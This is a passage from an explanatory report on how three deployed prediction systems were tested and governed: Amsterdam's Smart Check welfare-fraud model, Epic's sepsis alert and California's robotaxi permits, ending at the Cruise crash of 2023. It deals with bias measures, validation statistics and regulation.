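The features included the applicant's assets, any earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. In an invented example, the starting value is −0.4, an applicant's assets add 0.5, her many addresses add 0.3 and her earlier benefits subtract 0.1. The total is 0.3 and the score 0.57, so the model flags her. A caseworker can see that the addresses made the difference, because without them she would have scored 0.50 and would not have been flagged. The curves don't show whether having moved house often is a good reason to investigate someone.

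The city left out gender, nationality and age, along with postal codes, which can stand in for ethnic origin. But any of the remaining features might do the same.

The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations and their outcomes, so its training data depended on whom caseworkers had suspected and what investigators had decided. The city admitted that its labels for "investigation-worthy" applications left room for subjective judgement. If staff had been quicker to find fault with one ethnic group, the model could learn the same bias.

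### Two ways to count wrong flags

The city therefore tested the model for bias, and first had to decide what a fair result would look like. It chose the false positive share, which is the number of wrongly flagged people in a group divided by everyone in that group who applied. A rival measure, the false discovery rate, divides the same number by the flagged people in the group. Lighthouse Reports' figures for the first version of the model show how much depends on the choice. Per 1,000 applicants in each group:

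| | Dutch nationals | Other nationals |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 346 | 530 |
| Wrongly flagged | 137 | 177 |
| False positive share (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False discovery rate (the rival measure) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the city's measure the model was harder on foreigners, and by the rival measure it was harder on the Dutch.

A group's false discovery rate equals its false positive share divided by the share of the group that the model flags. Equal false positive shares therefore give equal false discovery rates only if the model flags both groups equally often. An accurate model would flag foreigners more often here, because by the city's own labels about 60% of their applications in these data deserved investigation, against 47% of the Dutch ones. Suppose the city reduced the wrong flags among foreigners from 177 to 137 and kept every correct one. The false positive shares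 would then be equal, but 28% of the flags on foreigners would be wrong, against 40% of those on Dutch nationals, so the gap in false discovery rates would have doubled.

The city preferred its own measure because it wanted to spread the harm of needless investigations evenly. It regarded the false discovery rate as mainly a measure of efficiency. That is a reasonable argument for a welfare office to make, though someone who believes a flag should be equally reliable for everyone will reject it.

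### From old applications to live ones

The city first ran the model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. By the city's measure, the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag foreign nationals than Dutch nationals, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag non-Western nationals as Western ones. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

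City staff then measured the bias of their own caseworkers, which few organisations do. Unlike the model's mistakes, the caseworkers' mistakes fell more often on women and Dutch nationals. Overall, the model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the process it was meant to improve.

To correct this, the data scientists reweighted the training data, making some past cases count more than others. Suppose staff had labelled 60 of 100 non-Western files suspect, but 45 of 100 Western ones. If each suspect non-Western file counts as 0.83 of a file and each clean one as 1.25, the weighted total is half suspect and half clean. Weights of 1.11 and 0.91 do the same for the Western files. A model trained on the weighted data is less likely to associate features common among non-Western applicants with suspect files, even though nationality is not one of its inputs.

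After reweighting, the false positive shares of Western and non-Western nationals were almost equal, but other gaps remained or grew. For example, the model had already been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents, and this gap widened. The city did not examine parenthood in its own bias analysis. In the city's internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers, and the city went ahead with a live pilot.

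The model screened nearly 1,600 applications during the pilot. It was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it was also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than others. The number of investigations rose, although the main purpose had been to reduce it, and the share that proved worthwhile hardly changed.

### Conflicting accounts of the pilot

Sources disagree about when the pilot took place. Lighthouse Reports dates it from June to August 2023. Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, gives April to August, and the city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the national Algorithm Register gives April to July. The difference remains unexplained, but all three date ranges include June and July.

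Accounts of the caseworkers' role also seem to conflict. According to the Pulitzer Center feature, a human reviewed the same applications as the model, whereas Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the old screening. The working procedure in the Algorithm Register could reconcile them. The model scored every application first. An enforcement officer then checked whether each flagged file deserved investigation, while other staff handled the rest and could still refer a file that worried them. People therefore looked at the same files, but only after the model had sorted them. Nobody screened the applications independently, so the city could no longer compare its model with its caseworkers on the same applicants.

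The disagreement about results is harder to settle. Openresearch.amsterdam reports that the city's final evaluation found that the model seemed to work better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. But if more people were investigated and the same share of investigations was worthwhile, the number of needless investigations must have risen. Lighthouse Reports' version is better supported because it uses counts of right and wrong flags for each group. However, when the city reran parts of its analysis for the journalists, it could not fully reproduce its earlier results.

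Both accounts of the bias could be right. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men (10%) and about 98 of the women (12.2%), a rate 22% higher for women. That gap is 1.4 standard errors, and chance alone would produce one at least as large about one time in six. If the model wrongly flagged twice as many people of each sex, the same 22% difference would be hard to attribute to chance. A pilot of this size can therefore show a troubling pattern without proving that the model caused it.

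### What went wrong

The model probably flagged too many applicants because investigation-worthy cases were overrepresented in its training data. Staff had labelled more than half of the training cases investigation-worthy, but in practice caseworkers flagged only about 7% of applicants. This is the same base-rate problem as in the insurer's fraud tool, and it also affects the threshold. If half of the training cases and 7% of live applications deserved investigation, an application scoring 0.56 would have only about a 9% chance of deserving it. Lighthouse Reports concluded that the threshold was probably too low and that raising it would have solved the excess of flags.

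Nobody has explained why the bias changed direction. Possible explanations include chance and differences between the people who applied in 2023 and those in the older files. The weights could also have overcorrected, because the data scientists chose them to balance the old data and the link between, say, nationality and number of addresses may have changed since then.

Or the fault may lie partly in how staff decided which flags were wrong. The pilot's errors fell on women and Dutch nationals, as the caseworkers' errors had. If staff were less likely to clear a foreign man than a Dutch woman with the same papers, fewer of the flags on foreign men would count as mistakes, whether a caseworker or the system had raised them. To test this, the city would have needed a second team to judge the same files without knowing the applicants' sex or nationality.

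### Who had a say

Before the pilot, the city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project. The city also carried out a human rights impact assessment, years before the AI Act would require one.

The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 welfare recipients and advocates, represented the people the model would score. City staff presented the plan to the Council in autumn 2021, and two more meetings followed. In March 2022 the Council advised the city to stop. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's personal data to find them was disproportionate. It also objected to using year of birth as a risk factor and to the lack of democratic control over such tools.

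In response, the city removed age and several other variables. These changes improved the model, and Openresearch.amsterdam presents them as a success for citizen participation. But the Council had advised the city not to use the tool, and the city used that advice to decide how to build it. The Council took no further part in the project. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the Council would ever have agreed, because its members feared another scandal. The Council no longer exists, and the city council has repealed the regulation it was based on (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024).

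Elected councillors heard about Smart Check in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to begin. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt that officials were informing the council when they should have been asking it. Bagchi (2025), in *AVG Onderzoek*, a study for the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, recounts that the city's court of audit came to a similar view that year. It found that the city's executive was leaving hard decisions about whether to use particular algorithms to others, though these were political choices. In October 2023, after the pilot had finished, the executive accepted the criticism in its reply, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023). The executive said that high-risk algorithms would in future need its approval, and that it would discuss with the council how much certainty about bias was attainable.

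The public could read about Smart Check in the Algorithm Register, a national website where Dutch authorities describe the algorithms they use. The entry lists the kinds of data involved and explains each human step. In it, the city also claims that the model treats almost all groups more equally than staff do and selects applications better. The city last changed the entry in September 2025. It now lists the tool as out of use, but it still includes those claims and omits the pilot's results.

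A register also informs only people who know to look for it, and registration is voluntary. Bagchi counted 66 entries from Amsterdam and none from Breda, which had used data to search poor neighbourhoods for fraud without a legal basis. In December 2026 the national benefits agency was still using an unregistered algorithm to find parents who might have to repay childcare benefits, according to Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026). The agency uses it to offer these parents help, but auditors had warned that fraud staff could read the notes from conversations with them. Amsterdam's executive agreed in its 2023 reply that the city should also inform people personally, and promised to work out how for each existing algorithm by the end of 2024.

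### The decision to stop

The team behind Smart Check wanted about 12 more months to test and improve the model. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, refused. In late November 2023 he told the council that he had decided to end the pilot because the city could not be certain the model did not discriminate. The council agreed in April 2024. The city estimated that it had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

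De Koning had seen the pilot as an experiment that was allowed to fail, and on this view it worked as a safeguard. The city had decided in advance to judge the model on bias and performance, tried it on a limited number of people, measured the results and stopped when they were bad. The model had appeared fair and accurate in tests on old data, so without the pilot the city might have used it on every application for years.

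Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam on its AI systems, thought the city should never have run the model on real applicants. He warned before the pilot that balancing the model by nationality could leave it unfair to smaller groups, such as migrant women, where bias would be hard to detect. He also doubted that a government is entitled to use data on people's past behaviour to judge what they will do, an objection that no adjustment to the model could answer. Amnesty International goes further and wants a ban on all risk profiling by public authorities (van Trigt, 2026, *Amnesty International*).

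The computer scientist Hilde Weerts, who studied fairness measures for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, takes a position between the two. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, she explains that such measures can reveal a difference between groups but not whether it is justified, and that discrimination can be established only after it has happened. If so, a city has to use a model on some people before it can establish whether the model discriminates. Weerts thinks careful use should be possible in some cases, but questions whether it is worth the expense.

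The pilot revealed a problem that the earlier tests missed, but the city could probably have found it with less risk to applicants. It could have run the reweighted model in shadow mode on new applications while caseworkers continued their own screening, and had experts recheck the flagged files without consequences, as it had done with the first model. This would have taken staff time, but the city could still have compared the model with the caseworkers. No pilot could have settled the Participation Council's argument about proportionality. The councillors could have voted on it in 2021, before the city spent most of the money.

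### Back to the caseworkers

When it dropped Smart Check, the city returned to a process that its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, was uneasy that people treated this as if the city had made no decision. The alderman had required certainty that there was no discrimination. No amount of testing could have shown that the model met that condition, and caseworkers don't meet it either. Requiring the model to treat people better than the caseworkers did would have been more useful, but the pilot's design made that impossible to check. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council told the reporters that the Council had always called the old process discriminatory.

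In Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a 2024 draft letter to the council, Groot Wassink acknowledged that the city cannot prevent bias in the handling of applications, because everyone has it. A second person checks every decision. The letter also announced a new pilot, without a model, in which staff would check some people at random as well as those who had aroused suspicion, to see whether bias plays a part. The city has also promised a report on its caseworkers' biases, but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

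## A sepsis alert in hundreds of US hospitals

Amsterdam tried its model on nearly 1,600 applications and stopped within months, whereas the Epic Sepsis Model was already running in hundreds of US hospitals when researchers published what they described as its first independent validation. Epic Systems, a leading supplier of electronic health records, released the model in 2018 as part of its software. Epic is the provider, and each hospital that turns on the alerts is a deployer.

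Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which a patient's organs start to fail. Its early signs are vague, but treatment is urgent. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research that links each hour of delay with a 4% increase in mortality.

### A new score every 15 minutes

The model computes a new score every 15 minutes from the vital signs, laboratory results and other entries in a patient's record. If the score reaches the hospital's threshold, staff get an alert and should check the patient for sepsis. Version 1 worked much like Amsterdam's Smart Check, but used fixed weights instead of curves.

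Researchers usually judge such a score by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the ranking measure used in the study of two German hospitals. Here it is the chance that a patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than one who doesn't. Suppose two patients with sepsis score 8 and 5, and three without it score 6, 4 and 2. Pairing each patient with sepsis with each patient without it gives six pairs. The 8 is higher than all three scores from patients without sepsis, and the 5 is higher than two of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A score that ranked every pair correctly would have an AUROC of 1, and one that ranked patients at random would average 0.5.

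A nurse who gets an alert needs to know how likely it is to be right. This is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the condition or go on to develop it. The same measure fell from 67% to 13% when the insurer's fraud tool moved from test files to live claims.

### The Michigan validation

Epic's documents gave version 1 an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked it on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan from December 2018 to October 2019, and got 0.63. The hospital's alert threshold was a score of 6. At that threshold, the published totals give these counts:

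| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| All stays | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of sepsis cases, although it raised alerts on 18% of all hospital stays. Its positive predictive value was 12%, so staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

Of the 843 sepsis patients the model found, most got antibiotics in time anyway. The 183 who did not amount to one for every 38 flagged stays. Some news coverage, including MedCity News' *Popular sepsis prediction model works ‘substantially worse’ than claimed, researchers find* (2021), reported that the model found 7% of the cases that clinicians had missed. But 183 is 7% of all the sepsis cases, so the model found a larger share of the missed cases than these reports suggest.

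Epic saw finding patients like those 183 as the model's purpose. A spokesperson told TechTarget that it exists to find the harder cases that clinicians might otherwise miss. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, the company also objected that the researchers had ignored the tuning a hospital should do first. It said that a threshold of 6 suited a rapid response team looking broadly for possible cases, and that ward staff should use a higher one. However, 6 was within the range Epic suggested, and a higher threshold would have missed more cases.

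If a nurse needs five minutes per alert, checking 38 alerts to find one patient whose treatment would have come late takes about three hours. Many hospitals would gladly give that time to prevent a death, but this assumes that the nurse still takes the 38th alert seriously. In a podcast interview quoted by MedCity News, Anand Habib, a doctor who wrote a commentary on the study, described a patient with lung disease whose breathlessness and fast heart rate set off the alert two or three times a day. Each time, he said, nurses wondered whether they were failing the patient.

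### What counts as sepsis

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explained that his team and Epic had defined sepsis differently. He didn't think Epic had made a mistake in its analysis. Epic had trained version 1 on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and it dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of the federal health agencies and left out scores from after a clinician had intervened.

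Suppose a patient meets the clinical criteria for sepsis at nine, the alert goes off at eleven, and a doctor first orders tests and antibiotics at noon. By Epic's definition, the model predicted sepsis an hour before its onset, but the patient had already had sepsis for two hours. Version 1 also used antibiotics as an input, so its score could rise because a clinician already suspected sepsis.

University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later Michigan study that used the live scores of 77,000 hospitalised adults to measure how much of the model's apparent skill came from this. With scores from the whole stay, the AUROC was 0.87. It fell to 0.62 when the researchers used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.53, barely better than chance, when they used only scores from before anyone had ordered a blood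 culture, which is when an alert would have been most useful.

Epic responded in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* that sepsis has no universally accepted definition, and that Sepsis-3, the current international consensus, didn't exist when the company developed its first model. Epic used Sepsis-3 for version 2, which it released in 2022.

Dutta and colleagues ran version 2 of the sepsis alert silently on 198,494 patient encounters at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, and evaluated the same scores against three official definitions of sepsis. Depending on the definition, the number of sepsis cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, and the AUROC from 0.85 to 0.94. A hospital that compares two vendors' accuracy figures therefore has to check first that both vendors defined sepsis the same way.

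### When COVID-19 arrived

The data for the 2021 validation end in October 2019, a few months before the pandemic brought a distribution shift that nobody had tested the model for. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts at hospitals in four health systems and aligned the counts by the date of each hospital's first COVID-19 case. Three weeks before that date, 9% of patients triggered an alert each day (953 of 10,159). Three weeks after it, 21% did (1,363 of 6,634).

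Part of the increase came from hospitals cancelling planned operations, which left them with fewer patients who were sicker on average. Even if none of the 3,525 absent patients would have triggered an alert, the original 953 daily alerts would have come from only 14% of the remaining patients, but the actual share was 21%. The rest of the rise came from 410 additional alerts a day, an increase of 43% in hospitals that had lost a third of their patients. The German study of older hospital records found no surge of alerts during the pandemic, so a hospital could not have known in advance which result to expect.

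The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported that there were too many. Nobody knows how many of the extra alerts were wrong, because Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy. Many COVID-19 patients were gravely ill, so some of the alerts may have been correct. However, hospitals had built their response to the alerts around bacterial sepsis, so even a correct alert could lead staff to the wrong treatment.

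Michigan later turned version 1 back on and used it until November 2024, when it switched to version 2. Its own researchers had published the AUROC of 0.63 more than three years earlier.

### Version 2 at four health systems

Version 2 is a different kind of model, made of many small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones. A hospital can also retrain it on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it in live use on 227,091 encounters, including emergency visits, at four health systems that had all retrained it first. To compare the systems, the researchers found the threshold in each one at which the model caught 60% of cases, which is a sensitivity of 60%.

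| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Share with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before onset | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |

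Version 2 did better at every site than version 1, which ran silently on the same patients and had AUROCs from 0.65 to 0.84 and positive predictive values from 7% to 14%. Version 2 also did well at the task version 1 had failed, with an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians had ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test.

The model had its highest AUROC at MetroHealth, but its alerts were more likely to be right in Oregon. The base rate again explains the difference. After the study's exclusions, about 64 in 1,000 Oregon encounters involved sepsis. The model caught 38 of these and wrongly flagged about 112 others, so roughly one alert in four was right. At MetroHealth, only 18 in 1,000 encounters involved sepsis. The model caught 11 of these and wrongly flagged about 39 others, so roughly one alert in five was right.

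The exclusions also make the model look better than it is. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour of care if the patient had no blood count yet, because such scores are unreliable. They therefore had to exclude patients who developed sepsis within that hour. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If the model catches 60% of the other 70%, it catches about 42% of the hospital's cases in time.

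Testing a model that staff already use may also distort the results. The study defined sepsis so that a patient has it only if someone orders cultures and antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both, the alert then counts as a correct prediction. This effect was probably small, because the share of patients with sepsis didn't change after the switch to version 2. The researchers would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals had come to depend on the alerts for patient care.

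### Why one threshold would fail

If Epic set the threshold at 37 for every customer, it would suit Emory, but the model would miss many more patients at Michigan, where it needs a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of cases. A threshold of 14 would suit Michigan but give Emory many more false alarms than necessary to reach the same sensitivity.

The thresholds differ because the score is not a probability. A score of 30 does not mean a 30% risk of sepsis, and after local retraining the same score may indicate different risks at different hospitals. The hospitals' patients also differ. At Emory, 72% of sepsis cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan. Sepsis that develops later is harder to distinguish from the illness the patient already has.

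A single threshold can fail even within one hospital group. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran version 2 silently at three Boston-area hospitals, without local retraining (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*). They used a threshold of 25, which Epic recommended for a first evaluation. Among patients under 34, the model caught 35% of cases and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of those without sepsis. Among patients over 69, it caught 67% but wrongly flagged 32%.

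### How many alerts per case?

The measured alert burden depends on whether a study evaluates the model per patient or per hour. Tuttle and colleagues first evaluated it per patient, as most studies do, by checking whether each patient's highest score had crossed the threshold. The AUROC was 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one. They then went through each stay hour by hour, checking each time whether sepsis followed within eight hours. For the same model and patients, the AUROC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

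The second count is closer to nurses' experience, because they receive alerts one at a time and don't know which score will be the highest. It also counts a false alarm on Monday for a patient who develops sepsis on Thursday, which the first method ignores. But its results depend on the time window. Wong and colleagues found that the four health systems would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case that began within 12 hours, or 4 to 8 if sepsis at any later point in the stay counted.

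Hospitals often mute an alert for some hours after it goes off. Wong and colleagues recommend this because it greatly reduced the number of alerts in their simulation. But in the Boston data, muting for eight hours lowered the AUROC to 0.53. Patients who later develop sepsis often set off early false alarms, and each one muted the alert when a warning might have helped. A hospital could avoid this trade-off by adding flagged patients to a sepsis team's watchlist, which would not interrupt the nurse.

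None of these figures measures whether the alerts save lives. Epic (2021) pointed to an independent study of its early warning system, which found that patients received antibiotics faster and had better outcomes. Dutta and colleagues discuss another study, in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital were 44% lower after one hospital introduced the alert. They warn that this before-and-after comparison relied on billing codes. A hospital that starts looking harder for sepsis will also find milder cases, so its sepsis death rate will fall even if no additional patient survives.

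### Still on the old version

According to Epic's figures in Wong and colleagues, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 in August 2025, but more than 100 organisations were still on version 1. Epic's customers choose when to switch, unlike chatbot users, whose provider can change the model overnight. This protects hospitals from unexpected changes, but it keeps a weaker model in use for years after its replacement comes out.

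The evidence against version 1 has grown since 2021. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) combined outside tests of Epic's prediction tools. Three studies of the sepsis model, covering 11 sites, gave a pooled AUROC of 0.65. Individual hospitals ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, so the pooled figure is a poor guide to how the model will perform at a particular hospital. Epic's tools for predicting readmission and the need for end-of-life care also did worse than the company had reported. Its deterioration index, which predicts intensive care transfers and deaths, roughly matched Epic's figure.

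Epic replied in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* that most of the studies concerned its first-generation models, and that it already advises customers to validate and adapt its tools locally. This is a fair defence of version 2, but it doesn't help patients in the hospitals that still run version 1.

### Who has to check

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, and software can be a device. The law exempts software that supports clinical decisions if it meets four conditions:

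- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as the trace from a heart monitor.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
- It gives recommendations to health professionals.
- It lets them review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't primarily rely on the software.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (guidance dated 29 January 2026) treats software that detects sepsis and raises an alert as a device, because the alert gives a specific diagnostic output and supports an urgent decision. Someone who has to act within minutes has no time to examine the reasons for an alert, and people in a hurry rely too heavily on automated suggestions. The FDA likewise intends to oversee software that predicts a heart attack within the next 24 hours, but it doesn't intend to enforce device rules against software that estimates a patient's future risk of one from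 weight, smoking and standard test results.

The guidance is not binding and does not by itself remove any existing alert from hospitals. Classifying an alert as a medical device would not guarantee that it is tested on each hospital's patients either. According to MedCity News, the makers of most decision-support software need only show that it is substantially equivalent to a device already on the market.

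#### Planning changes in advance

Device rules also fit awkwardly with a model that every hospital retrains, since a significant change to a device normally needs a new FDA review. Congress therefore authorised predetermined change control plans in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on their use for AI two years later. For a sepsis alert, a plan would work as follows:

1. The manufacturer describes the specific changes it intends to make, such as retraining the model on each hospital's own records.
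2. It writes a protocol for making them. The protocol covers the data, the retraining method, the tests and the results the new version must achieve, and how the manufacturer will release the update and inform users.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.
4. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device and authorises both.
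5. The manufacturer makes a change, runs the tests and keeps a record. If the new version passes, the manufacturer can release it without another submission. If it fails, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan.
6. For a significant change outside the plan, the manufacturer goes back to the FDA.

The EU's AI Act similarly doesn't require a new assessment for changes that the provider planned in the original one, which could encourage vague plans. The FDA makes vague plans harder to write by requiring the manufacturer to commit to a test and a pass mark for each change. Such a plan would probably cover local retraining, but probably not the step from version 1 to version 2, because Epic changed both the type of model and the definition of sepsis.

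A change plan covers only changes to the software. In April 2020 the patients at Michigan changed while the model stayed the same. A hospital will notice a change like that only if someone there keeps counting the alerts.

#### The model card rule

A hospital can't check a tool properly without knowing how its maker built it. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes a federal rule meant to supply this information. Since January 2025, certified health record software that offers a predictive tool has had to show users a list of 31 facts about it, often called a model card. The list includes the tool's intended use, training data, known limits and performance, and how its developer will maintain and monitor it.

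In December 2025, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, proposed removing the requirement. ONC's summary of the proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, says the aim was to reduce burden and costs for developers and healthcare providers. The final rule came on 26 October 2026 and cut 14 certification criteria instead of the proposed 34, as Landi (2026) reports in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*. It still removed the model card requirement, as Pennic (2026) confirms in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. Most of the rule takes effect on 27 December 2026 and the rest on 1 January 2027.

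A model card might not have prevented the trouble with version 1. Epic said in 2021 that customers could already see the formula, the accuracy figures and information about training, and a card would probably have repeated the AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 that outside researchers could not reproduce. It could still have helped a careful reader, since learning that the model predicted billing codes would have given a hospital a reason to run its own test. The $1.55 billion saving in Pennic's headline is for the whole rule, so it doesn't show what the cards alone cost.

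#### Testing at the hospital

In a 2025 article in *Health Affairs*, Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 American Hospital Association survey and found that 65% of US hospitals used predictive models, mostly from their health record supplier. Of those hospitals, 61% had checked the models' accuracy on their own patients and 44% had checked for bias. Hospitals with high operating margins were more likely to have done these checks, which suggests that money is part of the reason others had not.

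Hospital size also matters. Epic recommends retraining version 2 on at least 35,000 encounters, according to Patel and colleagues. The two smallest hospitals in the Mass General Brigham study had about 11,200 encounters combined in five and a half months. At that rate, each would need almost three years to reach 35,000 on its own.

A basic check takes much less. Patel and colleagues advise hospitals to at least run a model silently before anyone acts on it. Suppose a small hospital sees 1,000 patients a month and the silent model flags 14% of them, as in the Boston study. After about six weeks the hospital would have 200 flagged patients, whose records a doctor could review. If 15% of the flags were right, the margin of error would be about five percentage points either way, which is precise enough to tell staff roughly how many false alarms to expect for each real case. To learn how many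 cases the model missed, the hospital would also have to review some unflagged patients.

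## Robotaxis in California: permits, crashes and recalls

A company that wants to sell rides in driverless cars in California needs permission from two state agencies, granted in stages, whereas a US hospital can turn on a sepsis alert without asking a regulator. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether and where the cars may drive. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which also regulates ride-hailing companies such as Uber, decides whether they may carry passengers and charge fares. The largest operator is Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Waymo is both provider and deployer because it develops the driving software, owns the cars and runs the service.

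### From safety driver to paying passengers

The DMV adopted its current rules on 28 April 2026, a year after it put the first draft out for comment. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) summarises the three stages for cars:

1. The company tests with a safety driver, who sits at the wheel and can take over.
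2. After 50,000 miles of this, it can apply to test with nobody at the wheel.
3. After 50,000 miles of driverless testing, it can apply to deploy, which means opening the service to the public.

Heavy trucks need 500,000 miles at each stage. The company also has to write a safety case, a structured argument that its hardware, software and operations are safe. The DMV uses "deployment" only for the third stage, but pedestrians can encounter the same driverless cars during the second.

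The CPUC also requires its own permits. Its 2020 decision kept pilot rides free and let companies charge once they held deployment permits from both agencies. A permit covers only certain places and conditions. After the DMV approved a change to Waymo's operating area in November 2025, Waymo also had to file an updated passenger safety plan with the CPUC.

Much of the 2026 revision concerns cars already in service. A company must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds, and it must direct its cars out of an area within two minutes if local officials declare an emergency there. It must report system failures, stranded vehicles and hard braking as well as collisions. Since 1 July 2026, police who see a driverless car break a traffic rule can send a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer, which has 72 hours to respond, according to the law firm Covington's *California's New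 AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). From 2028, a separate state law will allow fines of up to $10,000 when a robotaxi obstructs emergency crews for more than 30 minutes, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026).

The DMV can now also impose targeted limits on fleet size, location, speed or weather, so it has options short of suspending a permit.

### How many miles would prove safety?

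Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research institute RAND asked this in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Americans were dying in road crashes at a rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles. The rule of three gives the distance n that a driverless fleet must cover without a death to rule out a higher rate:

n ≈ 3 × (100,000,000 / 1.09) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it is no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to do this. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. To measure its death rate to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive until about 96 people had died, or 8.8 billion miles at the human death rate.

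California's 50,000-mile requirement can expose a car that constantly misjudges junctions, but it can't reveal much about the risk of deaths. A system 100 times as deadly as the average driver would still have about a 95% chance of driving that far without killing anyone.

Less serious outcomes can be tested in fewer miles because they are more common. With about 77 injuries per 100 million miles, a fleet could show parity with human drivers after about 3.9 million miles without an injury. Companies can also stage dangerous situations in simulation or on a closed track, but only those that someone has thought of. No company could drive hundreds of millions of miles before opening to the public. Some of the evidence therefore has to come from public roads, and the permits control how many people are exposed to the risk while it accumulates.

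### The crash of 2 October 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had reached the final stage. In August 2023 the CPUC allowed it to sell rides in San Francisco at any hour. Within days its cars blocked emergency responders and froze at intersections, according to a background paper from the California State Assembly.

On the evening of 2 October, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing at Fifth and Market Streets, then drove off. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of a Cruise car with nobody inside. Cruise later hired the engineering firm Exponent to reconstruct what its car did:

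1. The car started braking too late to avoid her, ran over her and stopped.
2. The software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. It also lost track of the woman, although a camera had captured her legs.
3. After a side impact, its programmed response was to pull out of traffic.
4. The car drove forward about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 miles an hour, with the woman underneath.

She survived with severe injuries. The car pulled over, which makes sense after a scraped door, but Cruise had not prepared the software for a person under the car. Exponent judged that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and checked before driving on.

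Test driving alone was unlikely to reveal this problem. In its recall report, Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles, so a 50,000-mile test would have had at most a 1 in 200 chance of encountering one. To catch it in testing, somebody would have had to imagine the situation and stage it with a dummy.

### What Cruise told the regulators

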